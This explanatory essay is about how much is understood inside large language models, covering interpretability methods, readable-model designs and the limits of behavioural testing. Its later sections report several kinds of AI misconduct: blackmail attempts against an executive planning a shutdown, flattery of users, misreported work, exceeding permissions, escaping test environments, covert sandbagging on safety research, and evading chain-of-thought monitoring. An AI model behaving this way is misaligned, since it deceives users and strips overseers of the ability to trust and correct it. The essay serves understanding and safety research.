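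The comparison with evolution also fails because the two processes adjust different things. Evolution changes genes, which guide the growth of a brain that then learns over a lifetime, while gradient descent directly sets the parameters that the finished model uses. People choose the loss, the data and when to stop training, so "nobody designed it" is true of the algorithm inside a model but not of the model as a whole.

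Selective breeding is a closer comparison in that a person directs it. Farmers turned a wild grass into maize thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Selecting for one trait can also bring along another. Breeders gave pugs flat faces, and many pugs have trouble breathing as a result. But breeders start with a working animal rather than the random numbers that pretraining starts with, so breeding is a better comparison for the later stages of training, when developers use RL to adjust an already capable model. Breeders also know roughly what a new litter will be able to do, whereas developers may find out about a new model's abilities only after training it.

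Simon and colleagues point out that some technologies came before the theory that explains them. Steam engines helped to motivate thermodynamics, and engineers developed aeroplanes partly by trial and error before aerodynamic theory caught up. The aeroplane example counts against Yudkowsky, who had used flight to argue that builders need a concept of lift. The Wright brothers had that concept and measured lift in a wind tunnel, but they didn't have a full theory of it.

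These cases show that people can build useful machines before they have the theory, and that the theory later improves the machines. They are less reassuring about AI, where a different kind of understanding is missing. Steam engineers knew what the piston, valves and boiler each did but lacked the general laws of heat, whereas AI developers know the general rule that produced a network but not what most of its parts do.

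Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That goes too far if it covers everything people use without knowing how it works, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. The claim is more defensible if it covers only machines that people build from scratch and use for such a wide range of work.

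Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to emerge, as theories did for engines and flight, although they say that training large models is still "more alchemy than science". Parts of the theory are already useful. For example, developers can use one result to choose a learning rate on a small network and carry it over to a wider one. But the theory they expect mostly describes totals and averages, much as physics describes the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. It might one day predict a model's loss exactly without showing whether the model adds by rotating angles or in some other way.

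## How much is now understood about what happens inside large models?

Nanda and colleagues could study their small addition network almost neuron by neuron. In a language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers first need better units to study.

### Three features in two neurons

Researchers use "feature" to mean something a network represents, which can be as simple as a particular word or as abstract as a plan. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) acknowledges that the notion is still "fuzzy".

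A network with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron. It can still represent them all by spreading each one over several neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
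| Whales | 1 | 0 |
| Violins | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron reacts to all three subjects, so someone who watches only that neuron will struggle to say what it is for. But a later layer can still separate the subjects. It computes a score for violins by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the violin row and adding the two results. A text about violins scores 1 for violins and −0.5 for each of the other two subjects, so setting negative scores to zero leaves only violins.

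The arrangement fails when features occur together. If a text is about whales and violins, each scores only 0.5. If it is about all three, the neurons' values cancel out to zero, as if none were present. But if each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts that contain any of the three contain more than one. Large networks also have far more room for features. In a network 8,192 numbers wide, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1%, so the network can hold many more than 8,192 features with little interference.

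### Separating the features

Nobody knows in advance which features a language model has or which directions they lie in. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find them:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the numbers in one layer for every token.
2. The first half of the autoencoder turns each recorded list into a much longer one, with one entry for each candidate feature. It sets every entry below a threshold to zero.
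3. The second half tries to rebuild the recorded numbers. Each candidate has a direction, which the autoencoder multiplies by the candidate's entry before adding up the results.
4. Gradient descent adjusts both halves to reduce the total of

   reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features.

5. Researchers look at the passages in which a candidate is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas".

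The penalty makes the autoencoder separate the features. Without it, the autoencoder could copy the neurons one by one, which would rebuild the numbers perfectly but explain nothing. In the example, describing violins takes two non-zero numbers if the autoencoder copies the neurons, but only one if it uses the violin direction.

The features researchers find depend partly on their choice of λ and the number of candidate features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained related networks with between 300,000 and 30 million features on a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. So there is no agreed count of the features in a model.

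### Tracing one answer

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. To trace the steps, Ameisen and colleagues use a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. It predicts what a layer's neurons will put out from what they take in, so it can stand in for them. They then draw an attribution graph, which maps how features affect one another on a single prompt:

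1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning which earlier tokens each token draws on. They keep these patterns fixed.
2. They replace the neurons with transcoder features and add a correction wherever the two disagree, so that the output exactly matches the original model's.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, which is the feature's strength times a weight. If "Texas" has a strength of 2 and its weight to "say Austin" is 0.4, for example, it contributes 0.8.
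4. They remove the features and links that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and the behaviour explained by 20%.
5. They group related features by hand, then test the resulting explanation by altering the original model.

The last step is essential because the corrections guarantee the right output even if the explanation is wrong. Without them, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard ones, which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The corrections also have no interpretation, and holding the attention patterns fixed leaves unexplained why the model drew on one token rather than another.

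Even after step 4, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. The diagrams Anthropic publishes are therefore simplified twice, first by a program and then by people who decide which nodes to group together.

### What Claude 3.5 Haiku did

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In their simplest example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph showed both a direct path to the answer and a two-step path through features for Texas.

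Researchers tested the two-step route on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step, Texas, that appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

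The model's method for addition was less familiar. To add 36 and 59, it used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, while the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together, the two results determine the sum. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, the sum must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. It presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately, by training to predict the right digits. A model can therefore give a fluent, sensible account of its reasoning that doesn't match what happened inside it.

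Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of planning. Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words, including "rabbit", were already active. Suppressing them changed how the line ended. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead or their method had missed the planning.

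These are the successful cases, and the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate of a quarter is rough and subjective. It doesn't mean that researchers understand a quarter of the model, since they chose the prompts and most were short.

### Words the model could say

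A later Anthropic project looked only for concepts that a model could put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked important results on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from h, the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer. The same calculus that training uses can show how a small change in h would affect the numbers in the final layer, for that token and later ones. In a single prompt, the effect may reflect only what that prompt happens to require. So Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts to get a table of slopes for each layer:

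J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Multiplying h by J estimates h's usual effect on the final layer. The model's output table then turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that h tends to make the model output, now or later.

When the model was asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's internal numbers, leaving the rest unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

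They repeated this kind of swap on 50 two-step questions. Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and that the swap didn't work simply because the "ant" direction contained some "6".

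Similarly, when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 as the top number in successively later layers. This is much closer to how a person would do the sum than Haiku's method for 36 + 59, but it shows only the order of the intermediate results, and the model could still use parallel routes within each step.

About 25 of the lens's concepts are active at a time, and they never explain more than 10% of the variation in a layer's numbers. This small share understates their effect on the model's answers. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues split each intermediate concept into the part the lens could describe, which held 10 to 15% of its variation, and the remainder. Swapping only the first part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping only the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they also stopped the remainder from influencing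 the lens concepts.

### What happens without those words

Much of what a model does does not involve these concepts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal numbers. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently represented the language in more than one way, and the lens had found only the representation used to answer questions.

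A test with line lengths gave a similar result. The model could break lines of text at about the right column without any numbers appearing in the lens. When it had to state the length of a line, numbers did appear, and altering them changed its answer but not where it would have broken the line.

Gurnee and colleagues tested which tasks depend on the lens concepts as a whole by removing the ten strongest at each token, except words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed, while translation and summarising got much worse.

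Maths performance fell less when the model could write out its steps. This suggests that a chain of thought helps partly because the model doesn't have to hold intermediate results internally once it has written them down.

The lens can also reveal things the model doesn't mention. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and the model often wrote that the situation was a test. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 when Gurnee and colleagues removed the concepts connected with testing.

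In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. But the 13 attempts support Pachocki's worry that good test results become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. A clean reading from the lens wouldn't rule out bad behaviour either. Gurnee and colleagues warn that if such behaviour is well practised, it might bypass these concepts.

They call the set of concepts a "global workspace", after a theory in neuroscience in which the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. The comparison is about what the concepts do, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences. An outside write-up, Hugging Face's *J-Space*, applies the method to an open model and likewise concludes that the method neither shows nor rules out subjective experience.

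### Changing aims

Features that people can label aren't always useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which learns one direction from labelled examples, did better than classifiers built on the autoencoder's features, especially on kinds of request that weren't in the training examples. The team gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority. Later that year, it shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems where it could measure progress.

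This result counts more against using sparse autoencoders to detect known features than against using them to find new ones. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers have to know what they are looking for. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe can also detect information that a model holds but doesn't use. An autoencoder can reveal a feature nobody thought to look for, although autoencoders are expensive to train and someone still has to interpret what they find.

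The Jacobian lens takes fewer resources to use, but it also has limitations. It has entries only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" (an attempt to slip a model hidden instructions) appears as two separate words. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the researchers can't interpret some readings from later layers. They also can't predict which tasks depend on the concepts it finds.

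Researchers may also find only what is easy to understand. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that methods developed on simple, hand-picked cases may find the simple mechanisms researchers already expect. The Dallas and spider examples are such cases. The tests on altered models show that the explanations capture something real in those cases, but they don't show that the rest of the model works in a similar way.

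No published figure measures how much of a frontier model people can explain. The quarter of prompts, the 50% match and the 10% of variation measure different things in different models, so they can't be combined into a single estimate. Researchers have found and altered specific steps in large commercial models, but have explained only a small part of what those models do.

### Does anybody understand them?

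Journalists often put this more strongly. MIT Technology Review (2024) wrote of deep learning that "nobody knows exactly how—or why—it works", but it also quoted the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin as saying that researchers are "not completely ignorant".

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject this way of talking. They consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to apply mysterianism, the view that people can't understand the human mind, to machines that people built. They argue that experts know a network's mechanism because they designed it, and that they also know its purpose and the function it is meant to approximate. They add that people can't fully predict databases or pendulums either, yet nobody calls those mysterious. In their view, the word "understanding" has no technical meaning here and helps companies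 sell AI by mystifying it.

In a reply, kripken (2026) uses three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished:

| Level | Question | Chess program | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computational | What is the task? | Choose a good move | Predict the next token, then do well on later training tasks |
| Algorithmic | What steps and representations does it use? | For example, look three moves ahead and count the pieces | Mostly unknown |
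| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Code running on a chip | Additions and multiplications with recorded weights |

On this account, Guest and colleagues are right about the top and bottom levels, and the open questions are about the middle one. That level matters in practice. For example, an opponent who knows that a chess program looks only three moves ahead can set a trap that takes four moves.

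In a passage quoted by kripken, Guest and colleagues ask why understanding one unit shouldn't mean understanding thousands. The reply is that large collections can do things their parts can't. Large networks play chess at expert level, though a single unit is too simple even to identify the legal moves. Similarly, physicists already understood how individual particles move, but they still learned a great deal about collections of particles from statistical mechanics.

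According to kripken's quotations, Guest and colleagues accept that the data a network stores in compressed form is unknown. But there are many ways to compress the same data, and each is an algorithm. The modular addition network switched from memorising to rotating angles while its task, training data and equations stayed the same, so someone who knew all three still couldn't tell which method it was using.

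Some of kripken's other arguments are weaker. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network, run in a loop, can carry out any algorithm, but as kripken acknowledges, this doesn't show which algorithms training finds. The swapping experiments are better evidence against the claim that networks provide only correlations, at least if "correlations" means surface associations between words. Guest and colleagues could still reply that the step from Texas to Austin is itself a learned association.

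Much of the disagreement disappears if "we don't understand these models" means "we don't yet know most of the algorithms they learned". People can say this and still believe that models can be understood, and interpretability research would make little sense if they couldn't be. Guest and colleagues are right to object when people infer "it may have a mind" from "we don't know how it works", because ignorance of a mechanism isn't evidence of consciousness.

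However, developers may understand the top level less well than both sides assume. They know the function they asked a network to approximate only through the examples and rewards they used in training. As in the starfish example, two networks can match on all of those and differ elsewhere, and knowing the intended task doesn't tell developers which one they have.

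## What does opacity cost, and would readable models be less capable?

Researchers can change how a network is trained so that the result is easier to read, rather than training an ordinary network and then trying to work out what it learned. Estimates of the resulting loss of efficiency range from a small fixed penalty to a thousandfold increase in compute, partly because projects define "readable" differently.

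### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes a calculation very hard to follow by hand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers with nearly all of the connections missing. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

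Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest parts that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar pretraining loss. The one for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections.

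Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. The model chooses between one closing bracket and two by detecting opening brackets and averaging that signal over the whole text. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the researchers expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a simple one. It did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, so reading the sparse model had helped reveal a weakness in opaque ones.

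*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of a weight-sparse model's nonzero weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. This is partly because chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a developer with that handicap would be about three to four years behind. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way.

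Some researchers would like to build readable models as capable as GPT-3. If the compute penalty for readability stayed the same, training one would take between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, comparable to the training compute of recent frontier models. People might still be unable to follow the circuits for complicated behaviour.

Extra compute can reduce the trade-off between capability and readability. In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and raises the loss. But when Gao and colleagues made the model wider and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, both capability and readability improved.

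### A model with labelled concepts

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of readable designs, lists alignment with human concepts as another approach. Guide Labs used it for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

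Guide Labs first had a program label over a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. It then added a module just before the model's output layer. The module splits the list of numbers that reaches it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k comes from the labelled concepts, u comes from other concepts the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score for each possible token is the sum of contributions from these three parts. If "Austin" has a score of 5, for example, 3 might come from labelled concepts, 1.5 from unlabelled ones and 0.5 from the remainder.

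Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88% of the size of these contributions, a figure that includes unlabelled concepts. In the "Austin" example, the same measure would give 90%, although only 60% of the score comes from concepts with a human label. The module also explains only the last step. It holds about 4% of the parameters, and the rest of the network can still compute which concepts apply by any method.

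To measure how much the concept module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the module causes a small, fixed shift in the scaling laws, not a growing penalty. The fits are too uncertain to establish this for large models. For ordinary next-token models, adding the module lowered the estimated loss floor from 1.86 to 1.19. The models with and without the module used the same text and tokens, so such a large drop probably comes from the fitting. The smallest models with the module were also at an unusual disadvantage, because it held most of their parameters.

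Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling with other open models, most of which used at least twice as much training compute. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a test of school maths.

| Model | Average of seven tests | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
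| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, where its score rose from 14% to 44% after extra training on a mixture with more maths and code. These results show that a model with a concept module can be reasonably capable, but not how much the module reduces capability, because the models differ in data, design and compute. A better test would be to train a second 8-billion-parameter model in the same way without the module.

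One design choice does point to a trade-off. Removing the remainder, ε, would have forced every prediction to go through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model and kept the remainder because the model lost too much capability without it.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that people should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that doesn't match the opaque model perfectly is sometimes wrong, and one that did would make the opaque model unnecessary. Rudin also called it a myth that a more accurate model has to be harder to understand.

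She made that claim mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and past offences. One of her examples is a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. Many models often fit such data almost equally well, which makes it more likely that at least one is simple.

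Language is a harder case. Its raw data are tokens, and a token such as "bank" means little without its context. The model has to construct useful features itself, and researchers find these features hard to read. No short list of rules comes close to matching the abilities of a large language model.

But Rudin's examples also include computer vision, where the raw data are pixels and a readable model can be a deep network with some interpretable parts. Steerling is a similar compromise. Rudin's argument is therefore a good reason to look for readable language models, but it doesn't show that they can match opaque ones. So far, the method that makes individual connections readable takes an enormous amount of compute, while the one that may need little explains much less.

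*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether anyone ever needs a black box for high-stakes decisions, which it contrasts with low-stakes uses such as online advertising. Chatbots can fall into both categories, because the same model may write a birthday poem and then advise someone about chest pain. The law already rules out opaque models in some fields. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

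### Has understanding made models more capable?

If reading networks led to better ones, developers would have a commercial reason to do it. A clear early example comes from vision. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what each layer of AlexNet responded to. AlexNet had won the main image-recognition contest the year before. They saw that the first layer detected very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and that its filters moved across the image in steps that were too large. They made the filters and steps smaller, and the error rate fell from about 18% to 16.5%. The new first layer also did about 1.6 times as much arithmetic, so some of the gain may have come from compute.

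In 2023, Xiao and colleagues noticed that language models put a lot of attention on the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens are unimportant. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so when nothing in the text is relevant, the model still has to put the weight somewhere. Programs that deleted the oldest tokens to save memory therefore made the model's output much worse. The researchers fixed this by keeping just the first four tokens, which let models run stably over millions of tokens, although the models still couldn't use the deleted text. Gao and colleagues gave some of their sparse models a built-in substitute for these tokens, which made the circuits cleaner but barely changed the loss.

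These gains are useful but small compared with the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate at several hundredfold for a large 2023 compute budget. The transformer's inventors wanted a design that could process text in parallel, and Hoffmann and colleagues found a better split between model size and data by measuring loss. Neither advance depended on reading a trained network. Developers may have made larger, unpublished gains from interpretability, but the public cases don't suggest that opacity has held capability back much.

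### Learning about behaviour by testing

Opacity causes clearer problems after training, when developers have to find out what a model does by trying it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, recognised the problem within two days and began restoring the old version on 28 April, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

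OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had no test for flattery, although flattery was against its written guidelines for the model.

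Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The model flattered users in ways OpenAI did not intend, but flattery doesn't show that a model has a stable goal. Much of the failure was also due to ordinary bad testing. Flattery was a known risk, and OpenAI overruled the people whose impressions turned out to be right. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a mistake lasting only a few days could affect a great many people.

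Testing worked better with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't stay reliably within the limits of its tasks or describe its work to users well enough. In some tests, it misreported what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original press report didn't name them, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

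The same model had become less likely to give up on a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles without also making it exceed its permissions. This may be part of the explanation, since training that rewards finished tasks could also reward ignoring limits.

The tests showed OpenAI that something was wrong, but not why. The company plans to look for the cause, keep the same base model and use RL to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. RL might make the model more honest or might only teach it to avoid the false reports that testers catch, and its test scores could improve in both cases.

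### What reading the models might have added

Interpretability tools might not have helped much with GPT-4o. A probe for flattery would have needed labelled examples, and a developer who thought of collecting those could have written an ordinary test. The tools would have added more if they had revealed a change nobody was looking for. For example, OpenAI could have compared which features were most active before and after the update, though it is unclear whether flattery would have stood out among the other differences.

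Methods for reading a model's internals might have been more useful for GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that gives a false report may have lost track of what it did, or it may have kept an accurate internal record and written something else. The report could be identical in both cases, but better record-keeping would fix only the first problem. In principle, researchers could check whether the model was representing its real actions while it wrote the false report. Published work on other models makes this plausible but doesn't show that it would have worked here.

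Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers, and focusing on a narrow subject such as deception. They have tried bridges only on very simple tasks. In one, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through a bridge to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other type. Deception is far harder to define than a quotation mark, so this result is only weak evidence that bridges would work for deception.

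### Can people rely on models they can't read?

One argument for relying on behavioural tests comes from medicine. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials show that it helps. Understanding part of a mechanism can also mislead people. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. In a large trial, patients who took some of these drugs died more often than those who took a placebo. A partial explanation of a language model could give developers the same false confidence.

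Tests are most convincing when they resemble real use and a few failures would do little harm. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no serious failure. The developer can then be 95% confident that the serious failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, a rate that high would still mean 150,000 serious failures a week. Medicine has a similar problem with rare side effects, which is why regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them. Developers can similarly release a model gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

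The comparison is weaker in other ways. A drug stays the same after its trial, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year. A drug also can't recognise that it is in a trial. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the shelved model, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the new model is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running 10,000 more tests of the same kind won't reveal how it behaves elsewhere.

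Amodei made a similar point about deception in 2025. He said that testing for it by talking to the model is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is clearly unreliable. He wants developers to supplement ordinary tests with a "brain scan" that could find a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. This is encouraging, although those teams knew there was a flaw to find.

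Amodei expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses" as soon as 2026 or 2027, but reliable scans of very advanced models only within five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. Anthropic's nearer goal was to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He called for more research, for companies to disclose their safety practices, and for export controls on chips. He thought the controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. Even with two extra years, powerful AI would arrive before the scans unless AI came later or the scans came sooner than he expected.

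Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They accept that developers can build extremely capable models without understanding them, but argue that nobody can make such models safe with present knowledge. Training rewards a model's behavior, so it can't distinguish a model that shares its developers' goals from one that behaves well for other reasons. The difference may appear only when the model is capable enough to have options it never had in training. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but a much more capable system might be able to stop its developers from replacing it, so they might not have a chance to learn from their first serious mistake.

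In 2025, Amodei described arguments of this kind as vague and theoretical, and said there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world situations. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra does worse on some tasks when they are presented as safety research, often without disclosing it. Soares responded that such a surprise shows that "you have no idea what's going on in there" (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*).

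That overstates how little researchers know, since they can already trace and alter some of the steps inside large models. But he is right that developers keep discovering important behaviour they didn't foresee. These discoveries are much weaker evidence that a more capable model would pursue harmful aims and resist correction. Yudkowsky and Soares still support that claim mainly with their argument about what training can and can't distinguish.
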